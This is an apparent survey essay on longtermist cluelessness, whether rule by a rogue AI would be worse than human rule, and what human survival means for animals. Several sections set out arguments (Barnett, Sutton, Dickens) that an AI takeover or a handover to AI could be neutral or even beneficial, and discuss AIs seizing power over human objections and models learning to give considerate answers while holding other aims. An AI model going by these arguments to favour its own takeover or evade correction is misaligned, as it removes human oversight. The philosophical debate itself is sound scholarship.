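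Another commenter replied that "everyone dying" combines the deaths of people now alive with the absence of later generations. Nearly everyone is sure the deaths would be bad, but the dispute is about the absence. The reply does not refute Chappell's general point about starting premises, but it weakens his example considerably, since far fewer people feel certain that it would be bad if no more people came into existence.

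### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the most detailed case for cluelessness. It depends on unawareness, meaning that many important possibilities have never occurred to us and we can picture others only in outline. A gambler doesn't know how a die will land but can list all six faces. By contrast, the outcome "AI takes over" covers a vast number of very different worlds, and there may be other outcomes that nobody has thought of.

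DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action for its total consequences, we need grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such grounds, and shouldn't force ourselves to make a best guess.
3. Our picture of every action's total consequences is that coarse.

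It follows that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other by its total effects on everyone.

A common answer, which MacAskill gives at least for the unpredictable effects of changing who is born, is that unknown harms and benefits are equally likely, so they cancel out and we can go by what we can estimate. DiGiovanni replies that this balance is unstable. Someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might realise that the campaign could help a hostile AI win human sympathy and take over. That should affect what they expect of the possibilities they still haven't thought of, but nobody knows by how much. People may also be quicker to think of possibilities that interest them or make their favourite projects look good, so the ones they have considered may not be a fair sample.

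In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, which is research on how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are bad. He sorts futures by whether rogue AIs, benevolent humans, malevolent humans, or anything else ends up in charge. The effect of the research is the change in the probability of each kind of future times its value, summed over all four kinds.

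In one version, the research makes rule by rogue AIs 2 percentage points less likely. Benevolent human rule becomes 1 point more likely, malevolent human rule 0.1 points and the remaining futures 0.9 points. Rogue rule is worth 0.7, malevolent rule −0.2 and the remaining futures 0. If benevolent rule is worth 2, the research changes expected value by −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002, or about +0.006. If benevolent rule is worth only 0.2, the change is about −0.012, and the research does harm even though it worked as intended.

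The sign of the research's effect can also change when the value of each future stays fixed. In another version of the example, rogue rule is worth 0.1, benevolent rule 0.6 and the remaining futures −0.2, and the research makes rogue rule 0.2 percentage points less likely. If benevolent humans take over in every case where the research prevents rogue rule, the effect is +0.001. If one of the remaining futures, such as a war with new weapons, happens in four out of five of those cases, the effect is about −0.0003.

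DiGiovanni says that he made up the numbers. His point is that nobody can narrow them down enough to tell whether the result is positive or negative. Greaves and MacAskill think people can narrow them further. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which spending $100 on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni's example shows how easily the answer can change, but it doesn't show that the whole range of values is reasonable, and there is no agreed way to decide how wide the range should be.

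### Whether the argument proves too much

The conclusion applies to far more than extinction. A child saved from malaria by a bednet may have thousands of descendants, with effects as unpredictable as those of anything longtermists do. If only total effects count, someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument has no more reason to donate to GiveWell's charities than to burn the money. Kruus avoids this result because he makes an even guess about the far future, so the charities' good and bad long-term effects cancel out as well, which they don't do under imprecise probabilities.

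Critics such as Chappell think the result refutes the argument, since some actions are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can see an action's total consequences, so the feeling that one action's consequences are obviously better isn't evidence that they are. He thinks we can still have reasons to be honest and compassionate that don't depend on adding up consequences over the whole future. His view therefore removes one kind of reason for saving the child, but effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, have relied on that kind most.

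A related objection is that we sensibly choose jobs and medicines even though we never have complete models of anything. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement where we both understand well how things work and have succeeded consistently in similar cases, and that neither is true of the far future. Others note that some forecasters beat chance on hard political questions, and expect some of that skill to carry over to the far future. It may carry over a little, but that can't settle a comparison when the other evidence is much larger and conflicting.

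Refusing to rank options may also leave people worse off. Someone who can't compare A with B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, without making any choice they thought was bad. This objection holds only if each choice should depend solely on what is still to come. A person who remembers having held the better version of A can refuse the second swap.

Essayists challenged DiGiovanni's argument in August 2026 during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, count 76 essays in the competition for the best critique. Elliott Thornley won by arguing that some preferences are justified even by DiGiovanni's own standard. Suppose option A is worth +10 if the future is good and −10 if it is bad, option B is the reverse, and option C is worth −1 either way. If the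 probability of a good future ranges from 30% to 70%, maximality doesn't rank A or B above C. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 whatever the probability, so it is always better than C. This seems to refute the claim that no preference is ever justified, though it doesn't help anyone choose between A and B, the choice optimists and pessimists disagree about.

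Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to maximality. If A's expected value ranges from −1 to +99 and B's is exactly 0, the rule does not let us prefer A, because a small part of A's range is below 0. Vinding suggested degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of half their widths. For A and B that gives 49/50, or 0.98, which strongly supports A. If A ranged from −50 to +51, the measure would be about 0.01. This approach seems closer to how people reason, but it needs ranges with fairly definite ends, and one of the judges, Jesse Clifton, thought that ours are hopelessly fuzzy.

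*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of time to think through facts we already have. On that model, people can estimate how much they are missing and keep deliberating until the risk is small. It is less clear that this would help with facts nobody has discovered yet.

The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Clifton has written with him on the subject.

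### Setting effects aside

Many people instinctively ignore the effects they can't judge and act on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this instinct into two precise rules. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside every individual for whom we can't say which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing identifies the largest groups of individuals for which we can say which option is better overall, and favors the option that is better for those groups.

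Suppose a choice between A and B affects Ann, Bob and Cai. Compared with B, A leaves Ann 1 unit of welfare worse off. It also makes either Bob or Cai 12 units better off and the other 10 units worse off, and nobody can say which of them is more likely to gain. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Bob and Cai aside because A could be good or bad for each of them. Only Ann's loss then counts, so we should choose B. Under top-down bracketing, we consider all three together and should choose A, because total welfare is higher by 12 − 10 − 1 = 1 unit whether Bob or Cai gains.

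So the bottom-up rule can recommend an option that is certain to be worse in total, a drawback that Kollin and colleagues acknowledge. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), the pseudonymous essay that shared second place, defends the rule by arguing that reasons to help people come from individuals rather than from totals. Ann has a clear complaint against A, but nobody has one against B.

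But what the rule recommends depends on how we pick out the individuals. If we call whoever would gain from A "Winner" and whoever would lose "Loser", then A is certain to give Winner 12 and take 10 from Loser. Nobody is left to set aside, so the bottom-up rule recommends A after all. Mogensen, the third judge, raised this kind of problem. DiGiovanni thinks that moments in people's lives may be better units than whole people, and other versions of bracketing use regions of space and time. Different units can give different answers, so someone who wants a particular answer can pick the units that produce it.

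Bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may set aside different effects. Kollin and colleagues describe a way to apply their rules to a series of choices so that people don't trade in circles at a loss.

They argue that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work aimed at the far future, because we can see that a bednet helps the child who sleeps under it. As a judge, DiGiovanni was less confident. Giving out bednets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the bottom-up rule can't set all of them aside, and we are clueless about how their gains and losses balance. If bracketing does remove the far future from consideration, preventing extinction is still good for the people alive now, but on Kruus's figures it is less cost-effective than health charities.

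### Leaving the choice to wiser successors

Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want to keep the choice open. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, there is great option value (the value of being able to choose later, when we know more) in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill suggested in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

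If this were right, survival could be better than extinction even if the probabilities are imprecise. In the earlier example, the future was worth +100 or −100, with a 30% to 70% chance of being good. If our successors could recognise every bad future and end it at a value of 0, survival would have an expected value between +30 and +70, so it would be better than extinction at every probability in the range.

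In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from the thesis on uncertainty about the long-term future, Rozendal replies that the option has value only if our successors are both able and motivated to use it. People who were wise, well coordinated and eager to do good would be unlikely to produce a terrible future in the first place. In the futures we should fear most, the people or systems in charge are indifferent, malicious or unable to cooperate, and they wouldn't give up power just because the world was going badly for others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made the same point earlier.

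If our successors escape only one bad future in ten, the value of survival in the example ranges from −33 to +43, so we still can't tell whether survival is better than extinction. They would have to escape about 57% of bad futures to make survival better across the whole range. For someone who thinks good and bad futures are equally likely, escaping one in ten is enough, because it raises the expected value from 0 to +5.

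Rozendal allows for a few cases in which a wise civilisation has good reason to change course. It might, for example, create billions of digital workers, believing that they feel nothing, and then discover that they suffer. If most future harm comes from honest mistakes like this, the option to change course could be very valuable. Factory farming is a discouraging precedent, because many people know about the suffering and buy the meat anyway.

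A small group could also gain control of the option and choose extinction for everyone when the future looked overwhelmingly good. Bostrom's argument depends on our successors having great power and tending to use it wisely, and preventing extinction ensures at most that they have the power.

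## Whether rule by a rogue AI would be worse than human rule

An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the reachable stars empty, but an AI system that took control would probably settle them itself. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth V_human − V_AI, the value of a world run by humans minus the value of one run by AI systems. Doubts about humanity's future are not enough to determine whether this difference is positive, because the same doubts, or worse ones, may apply to the AI's future.

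In most of this debate, alignment means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. An unaligned AI has aims of its own, but it counts as rogue only if humans also can't correct it. Some of the disagreement below comes from confusing unaligned AI with rogue AI.

### Children or corporations

In 2018 Paul Christiano considered whether it could be good for an unaligned AI to spread through the universe and get what it wanted. He had met many people who felt we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they chose to do. He suspected that they were picturing AI as like the children we raise, and thought it would be just as accurate to compare it to the corporations we create. Automated children might fill the galaxies with a strange machine version of art, while an automated PepsiCo might fill them with whatever maximises its profit. Christiano didn't think AI would be much like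 either, and offered the corporate comparison mainly to make people rely less on the comparison with children.

He also distinguished two easily confused questions: whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and so deserves decent treatment, and whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A tyrant can feel pain and should not be tortured, but that doesn't justify letting him run the country. Christiano worried that compassionate people would begin by arguing for treating AI systems well and end up arguing for giving them the universe. Developers may soon be able to build systems optimised to seem sympathetic, and an automated company such as PepsiCo could become better than humans at seeming human. But he also acknowledged the opposite danger, that humans can be terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy.

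When pressed for a number, he guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to build an aligned one. He said more thought could take this down to 0% or up to more than 90%. If an aligned future is worth 100 and an empty one 0, a takeover would lose 75 by his guess, and anywhere from under 10 to 100 across his range. Human control is better on all of these figures, but if the loss is under 10, AI takeover would be a much smaller problem than an equally likely asteroid strike that caused extinction.

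### Barnett's case that the two may be about equal

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argued that for a total utilitarian the difference between human rule and rule by an unaligned AI might be close to zero. Utilitarians want lives to go well, or preferences to be satisfied, regardless of whose they are. If AI systems matter morally, a utilitarian has no obvious reason to prefer an aligned AI, which would satisfy human preferences, to an unaligned AI, which would satisfy its own.

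If aligned AI led to more conscious beings with good lives, that would be a reason to prefer it to rogue AI. Barnett considered two ways this could happen. Aligned systems might be more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious, or more likely to want to create conscious beings.

He found little support for the first. An unaligned AI that makes paperclips could be conscious and enjoy its work, though people tend to imagine it as mindless. Someone who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from getting it, even though that goal is no nobler than making a paperclip. Consciousness also seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. Leading theories describe consciousness as a way of processing information, which a computer could presumably do. Developers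 would also probably train aligned and unaligned systems on much the same data, so it is hard to see why only the aligned ones would be conscious.

Barnett took the second possibility more seriously. Some humans are total utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy beings, so an AI that shared human preferences would give that aim some weight. But such people are rare. Apart from having children, which people are doing less and less, few humans express any wish to add conscious beings to the world. When humans do create them in large numbers, they usually want to use them, as with livestock. Many people also have preferences that conflict with utilitarian aims, such as keeping wild places wild when the same land could hold data centres running immense numbers of happy minds.

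An AI trained largely on human writing would learn human ideas about what is valuable, even if it didn't end up with exactly human preferences. Barnett thought it could be about as utilitarian as humans, or more so, because humans aren't very utilitarian.

He also predicted that if people solve alignment, they will spend most of the resulting wealth on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, American households spent only about 3% of their budgets on gifts and charity. Whether the AI workers producing these goods are conscious will depend mainly on whether conscious workers are cheaper to run, and that will be much the same whether the customers are humans or machines.

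Barnett concluded that the value of alignment to a total utilitarian is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral. In the comments, he put the chance that alignment work makes things worse by that standard above 30%, and maybe above 40%. But being uncertain about the value doesn't make it neutral. If human control has a 60% chance of being better by some amount and a 40% chance of being worse by the same amount, its expected advantage is a fifth of that amount, which would be enormous in a future as large as the one Bostrom described. For the value to be about neutral, the odds would have to be almost even, or the worse cases more extreme than the better ones. Barnett could instead say that nobody can put numbers on the odds at all, but that would be DiGiovanni's argument.

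### What his other two moral views imply

Barnett compared three moral views and found the first and third in the table below the most convincing. He supported alignment work, mostly because of the third.

| What matters most | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the future with happy beings | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the aim is alignment |
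| Preserving the human species for its own sake | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| People alive now or in the near future | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction, or something about as bad for them, is below one in three |

The second view would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and billions of early deaths as a result, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects it as speciesist because it rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as ours. He says his three views don't cover everything, and they leave out someone who wants human languages, friendships and unfinished projects to continue but doesn't think human welfare counts for more than anyone else's. On May's view, for instance, the world would lose something good if art and science disappeared, and a universe of contented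 machines might not replace it.

The one-in-three figure comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare. If welfare levels off as people get richer, the model implies far more caution, unless AI also extends lives. For example, if advanced AI would extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, that person breaks even, in expected years, at a one-in-three risk of death, because two thirds of 60 is 40. But this assumes the alternative is never having advanced AI, and people would lose much less by waiting a few years for it. Barnett grants that a brief pause could benefit people now alive if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

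### The good that someone aims at

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett in the comments about where value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from agents who are trying to create it, and very little from minds that happen to be conscious while producing something else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made the same argument about deliberate effort, but here it applies to both human and AI rule. If most humans and most AIs would be selfish, their selfishness roughly cancels out, and the comparison depends on the altruists in each world.

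Barnett answered that if an AI gives itself an intensely good experience, a utilitarian should value that as much as if the AI had given it to someone else. Greenblatt agreed in principle but thought selfish happiness would add little value, because there are only about ten billion humans, they are probably very inefficient at turning resources into welfare, and selfish rulers have little reason to create more beings. He also doubted that AI systems trained by current methods would want experiences for themselves. He expected them to want particular outcomes in the world, and those outcomes might contain no experience.

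Barnett used the point about numbers to argue the opposite. If alignment makes a small human population extremely rich, a utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of poorer AIs. This follows from the total view, but it assumes that a rogue AI would create a large population of beings who enjoy their lives, which is disputed.

Greenblatt answered the worry about selfish humans by arguing that altruists could trade. Suppose people who want to do as much good as possible own 10% of everything, and people who compete for status own the other 90%. The status-seekers may want land on Earth or the prettiest stars, which don't take much computing power. If they trade two thirds of their computing power for these, the altruists end up with 10 + 60 = 70% of all computing power. So the small share of income that people now give away doesn't limit how much good they would do. But Greenblatt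 admitted that fashions in status could work for or against the altruists, and a minority of altruistic AIs, if there were one, could make the same trades.

### Known values and unknown ones

Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, thought it would be wild to expect utilitarian aims to do better under AIs whose values we don't know than under humans, some of whom we know are utilitarians. In his toy model, there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including the one you care about. An AI aligned with humanity gives your value a weight of 1/1,000. A rogue AI holds S values chosen at random from the million. It has an S/1,000,000 chance of holding yours, and gives it a weight of 1/S if it does, so the expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever S is, which makes human rule a thousand times better for your value.

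This model's conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that an AI's values are drawn at random. Barnett rejects that assumption because developers will train AI on human data and shape it to be useful to people. He also thinks "create lots of good experiences" is a simple aim that many kinds of conscious beings would arrive at, much as separate civilisations might all come up with pyramids. Shah replied that people became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. He thinks there is a good chance that an AI will lack any given human trait of this kind, so on average AIs will be less utilitarian than humans. Barnett mentioned anecdotal evidence that humans who share other people's feelings less are more often utilitarians. Shah thought that extending a pattern among humans to machines is a terrible way to make predictions, and he seems right.

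Someone who is unsure whether an AI would give what they value as much weight as humans do, or practically none, should expect AI rule to be worse than human rule. If each has a 50% chance, AI rule is worth half as much. For the two to be equal, the AI needs some chance of doing better than humans, such as a 25% chance of giving three times the human weight, alongside a 25% chance of the same weight and a 50% chance of none. Barnett thinks AIs do have some chance of doing better. He guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person in a meaningful sense, and he expects AIs to lack some human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the love of untouched nature. Shah answered that they could just as easily lack the intuitions that make some humans utilitarian.

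Barnett also compared AI takeover with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Nobody knows what our great-grandchildren will value, and utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Anyone who fears losing their values to machines should perhaps also fear losing them to descendants. Shah said he would be worried if future people believed in nothing but war and slavery, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI because they share more of his background. The comparison shows that human control doesn't guarantee our values will last, but it doesn't show that the two risks are equally large.

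Greenblatt guessed that, from his own perspective, control by other humans would achieve 5 to 20 times less value than the best use of the resources, and control by an unaligned AI 20 to 100 times less. If the best use is worth 100, control by other humans is worth 5 to 20 and control by the AI 1 to 5. A takeover would then destroy about three quarters of the value of human rule if we compare the high ends of these ranges, or four fifths if we compare the low ends. However, the two ranges touch at 5, and he expected both kinds of ruler to waste most of the potential.

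He also said that the existing written arguments for human control based on its long-term effects were relatively weak, and that this was embarrassing for a field in which longtermism is fairly common. His own case for human control relies on his expectation that thoughtful humans would come to agree with him more than AIs would, which he said he based on broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis.

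The two sides had been discussing different kinds of AI, which became clear only late in the exchange. Barnett explained that he used "unaligned" to mean something like an employee, who doesn't share the employer's preferences but is docile and fits into the surrounding culture. He assumed that developers would keep using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the outputs people prefer when they compare several. Shah thought much of this sounded like successful alignment.

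This weakens Barnett's argument as a defence of rogue AI. A docile system with slightly different aims isn't rogue, and it might never take control from anybody. V_AI concerns systems that would seize power if they could and keep it over human objections. That behaviour is some evidence that they put little weight on what billions of other beings want, which makes the employee a poor model for them. It doesn't prove that a rogue AI would be worse than we are, because humans have treated animals in much the same way.

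### Whether the machines would feel anything

For a hedonist, a universe run by machines that feel nothing and create nothing that feels is worth zero. Barnett imagined a critic who gives unaligned AIs only a 70% chance of being conscious. If human rule is worth +10, and AI rule is worth +10 if the AIs are conscious and zero if they aren't, then AI rule has an expected value of +7, which is 3 less than human rule. Barnett replied that AI minds might get more value out of the same matter than human brains do. If they got twice as much, the expected value of AI rule would be 0.7 × 20 = +14. But humans with aligned AI could build equally efficient minds, so this helps his case only if they wouldn't do so.

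Shah gave a technical reason to doubt that AI systems would feel pain or pleasure. Animals seem to use these feelings to learn, and their brains have to learn and act at the same time. Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which measures how well a network did and then adjusts the numbers inside it. The network never receives that measurement as an input, so it may have no need for anything like pain. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at 20%, which he called a very made-up number, so his estimate leaves plenty of room for machines that feel.

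Another commenter explained why the octopus argument doesn't persuade many people in this field. These people think of intelligence as the power to steer the world towards a goal, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as things that humans happen to steer towards. On this view, consciousness could evolve in many species and still play no part in what makes an AI effective. The commenter thought this view was probably wrong. If it is, AIs would more likely be varied and conscious, and their civilisation would have at least some value. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences whether or not anyone feels the satisfaction may see value in that civilisation even if the AIs are not conscious.

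Existing models provide only limited evidence about what a rogue AI would be like. They learn from human writing about feelings, and developers then influence how they talk about themselves, so a model could describe an inner life without having one, or deny having one when it did. Their apparent values are also hard to interpret, because training rewards considerate answers and a system with quite different aims could learn to give them. Greenblatt thought the relevant question was what preferences training would produce in those AIs that later succeed in seizing power. Kind behaviour in an ordinary model is some evidence that it won't try to seize power, but much weaker evidence about what a system that did try would do with the galaxies.

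Whether AIs are conscious also affects how good human rule would be. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from becoming a threat without mistreating them. The measures that keep a system under control, such as altering its values or confining it, might be serious wrongs if done to a person. Suppose a human-run world contains +10 of human welfare and −6 among the AI workers it controls, for a total of only +4. Barnett has suggested that the capacity to suffer could make AIs more productive or cheaper to train, which would give human consumers a reason to keep that capacity.

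A rogue AI might treat its AI workers no better than humans would, so discovering that AIs can suffer wouldn't by itself favour human or AI rule. It would be a reason to value a world of flourishing AIs more and a world that used suffering AIs as tools less, whether humans or AIs ruled it.

### Whether evolution discredits human values

Barnett's case against giving human preferences a special place starts from utilitarianism. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine a challenge that doesn't assume utilitarianism. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values the same way, because natural selection favoured whatever attitudes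 helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Buhler treated hopes for the future similarly.

Some of these arguments challenge all our moral beliefs. If one of them succeeded, nobody could say which values an AI ought to have, and there would be no more reason to prefer a rogue AI's values than our own. Dale and Saad consider these sweeping arguments arguably the least plausible. Others challenge only some attitudes, such as the wish for retribution or favouritism towards one's own group or species, and these do more to weaken the claim that an AI should simply do what humans want. Dale and Saad say that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it".

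All this lowers V_human without raising V_AI. An AI that learned its values from human writing would inherit many of the same biases, and accidents of training would add others that are no better at tracking moral truth. The argument would favour the AI only if the AI identified its unreliable values and dropped only those. Some people expect a superintelligence to do this because they think anything intelligent enough would discover what is right and want to do it. Christiano saw no law linking intelligence to morality in this way, and Barnett can't appeal to one because he doesn't believe in objective moral truths.

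Dale and Saad worry that an AI that takes debunking arguments seriously could go badly wrong. An AI that correctly learns to reject prejudice against other species, because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, might notice that our attachment to friends and family has similar origins and reject that too. Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than too much, since people can correct a mistaken value later if nothing irreversible has happened.

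One arrangement they propose is a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks that acts only with wide agreement. In the simplest version, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. The testers give them made-up evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person (also made up) in return for a slightly larger budget. The design passes if at least one copy refuses.

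Preferring inaction makes sense only if someone keeps the power to make corrections and the present is tolerable in the meantime. Humans would have lost that power after a takeover, and people who think about factory farms may not accept that the present is tolerable.

### Handing over on purpose

Letting a rogue AI take over is an odd response for a utilitarian who finds human preferences so unpromising. Greenblatt said that if he shared Barnett's expectations about how humans and AIs would use their resources, he would campaign for humanity to hand most of its resources to an AI built to have good values. A few people hope for something like this. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it, and the writer Daniel Faggella calls an AI that would deserve that role a "worthy successor".

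Christiano proposed that an AI is a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth +100 and extinction 0, a good successor has to be worth at least +90. His guess of 25% for unaligned AI in general suggests that most unaligned AIs would fail this test.

He did think some could pass. If a civilisation of aliens had developed much as ours did, he would feel uncomfortable treating them as worthless just because we got here first. So he imagined simulating evolution on an Earth-like planet until it produced a civilisation, then giving that civilisation the real world if its members were the sort who would do the same for others. He called this strategy implausible and used it only to show that an AI needn't share our preferences to be a good successor. But companies don't build AI this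 way, so the example gives little reassurance about the systems they do build.

Christiano still strongly preferred alignment because it preserves the option of choosing a successor later, and a commenter on Barnett's post made the same argument. Barnett objected that waiting also hands the world to successors with unknown values, because the people now alive will die of old age and the next generation will replace them. He is right that delay has this drawback, but humans who don't build a successor now can still decide to build one next century, while an AI that has taken control by force seems unlikely to return it. The value of keeping the option depends on how likely humans are to use it well, and Rozendal doubted that they would.

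The most common worry about deliberately handing control to AI is that even an AI that pursued the good would make a world we'd find alien. An essay from Forethought replies that the handover only has to be better than the alternative, and that the default future is likely to fall far short of what it could be. Human values will also change dramatically over long periods, so the future may be alien anyway. The essay suggests a deal in which today's values govern our region of space and the AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. People now alive would give up very little, but the deal would require AIs that keep their promises and want what is good. A rogue AI wouldn't necessarily do either, so the arguments for a deliberate handover don't apply to a takeover.

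### Rule that is worse than nobody's

A rogue AI could do worse than waste the universe, although most of the estimates above assume it couldn't and so run from zero upwards. An AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if pain were an efficient way to control them. Pain evolved in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be an easy solution to find. Human employers have at least some empathy, and workers who can bargain, strike or vote give them further reasons for restraint. An AI that ruled alone might have neither the empathy nor those reasons. But if Shah's point about learning is right, the AI's workers might have no use for pain. A ruler that wants only paperclips also has no reason to hurt anyone once it is secure.

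Conflict could give a rogue AI a reason to create suffering, through the kind of blackmail that Brauner and Grosse-Holz mentioned. A rival would threaten an AI that valued only paperclips by threatening to destroy paperclips, but a rogue AI could threaten humans, or an AI that shares human concerns, by threatening to create minds in agony. A universe divided between a rogue AI and humanity might therefore contain more suffering than one the AI held alone, even though the divided universe sounds better to humans.

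Almost-aligned AI raises a similar problem. Suppose developers made an AI that cared about keeping the human species alive but about nothing else that humans value. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader expected such an AI to store people unconscious in self-sustaining containers, since people who suffer might try to kill themselves. Another thought the outcome would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. An AI that aimed only to make paperclips would have no reason to keep people around. An AI with aims closer to ours will have more to do with minds like ours, so a mistake about what is good for them could matter more.

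For someone who gives great weight to suffering, this could mean that successful alignment research does more harm than good. Imagine 100 possible futures in which a rogue AI would have taken over, each worth −5. Research turns 95 of them into human-run futures worth −2 each and the other five into near misses worth −100 each. The total falls from −500 to −690, even though the research worked as hoped in 95 cases. With only one near miss, the total rises to −298. With about three, it would be roughly the same as without the research, and nobody knows whether the real rate would be higher or lower. An optimist who values each human-run future at +100 would still consider the research beneficial as long as fewer than about half of the futures became near misses.

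## What human survival would mean for farmed and wild animals

Barnett and his critics argued mostly about humans and machines. Other animals complicate the comparison, because humans farm them in huge numbers and an AI system that took control of Earth would probably have no reason to. Jim Buhler started from this point in an essay for the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* in March 2026. The debate was about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans at virtually all mental tasks, will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. Buhler asked whether preventing an AI takeover is good for animals and concluded that nobody has good reason to assume it is.

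### Buhler's argument

Farms exist because people want what animals produce, so Buhler expects almost no farming to continue if humans lose power. A rogue AI might keep the farms running, but that would be a strange coincidence. Humans who stay in control may eventually give up farming, but a takeover would end it sooner. If farmed animals' lives are mostly bad, as Buhler assumes, then preventing a takeover adds to their suffering, even if only a little.

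Preventing a takeover can then be good for animals overall only if it helps wild animals more than it harms farmed ones. (Buhler counts digital minds with humans to keep the question about animals.) He examines four ways wild animals might benefit.

Humans could fill other planets with happy animals. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has invited utilitarians to consider something like this, but Buhler knows of nobody who argues that it will happen. People who wanted to create many happy beings would almost certainly choose humans or digital minds.

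Humans could preserve wildlife that a rogue AI would destroy. This benefits the animals only if their lives are worth living, and most ethicists who write about wild animals think the animals would be better off not being born. Buhler prefers to suspend judgement, but he thinks nobody is entitled to assume that wild animals' lives are worth living.

Humans could also help wild animals on purpose. Buhler doubts that they will on a large scale, because people may become much kinder to animals and still not worry about suffering that humans didn't cause. If they do try, their changes to an ecosystem could easily backfire. The gains would also have to make up for the harm humans accidentally cause wild animals through, for example, painful pesticides, underwater noise and wildfires.

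The most popular of the four ideas is that most wild animals have bad lives and that humans will reduce their numbers without particularly meaning to. The essayist Matthew Adelstein is about 65% confident in this view. Buhler found nothing in Adelstein's reasons that makes 65% more sensible than 37%, a figure that would support the opposite conclusion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected wild populations to keep shrinking because they have shrunk in the past. Buhler objected that they gave no reason to trust this trend in a future that could be very different.

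Wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones, but helping them would outweigh the harm on farms only if humans relieved enough of their suffering. Suppose farmed animals suffer 100 units a year and wild animals 10,000. An AI takeover would remove all 100 units of farmed suffering. If humans stayed in control and relieved 0.5% of wild suffering, they would remove only 50 units. They would have to relieve more than 1% for animals to be better off under human control.

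The bracketing rules seem to allow us to set animals aside if the effect on them is so unclear, and count only the benefit to humans. Buhler answered that we could just as well group humans with wild animals, set that group aside because the total effect on it is unclear, and count only farmed animals. Preventing a takeover would then look bad. He doesn't draw that conclusion, and thinks we may have to stay agnostic about whether the total effect on animals is good or bad.

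### What would happen to wildlife without humans

Whether preserving or shrinking wild populations is good for animals depends on whether their lives are good or bad. The effect of human survival also depends on whether wildlife would outlast human control, so there are four cases.

| | Wild lives mostly bad | Wild lives mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife would outlast human control | Survival helps wild animals if humans reduce their numbers or their suffering | Survival harms them if humans reduce their numbers |
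| Wildlife would disappear with human control | Survival harms them, unless humans make their lives good | Survival helps them by keeping them in existence |

A pandemic that killed every human would leave most wildlife alive, as in the top row. The forum post *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* therefore distinguishes human extinction that leaves nature intact from the end of all life on Earth.

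An AI takeover might belong in the bottom row. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should choose between causes, commented on a 2025 forum *Poll* that an AI that killed all humans would have about an 80% chance of killing all sentient animals too. He says in his *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* that a misaligned AI would most likely be better for animals than the status quo because it would end wild animal suffering. He also sees some chance that it would greatly increase suffering in the universe, and doesn't know how to account for that.

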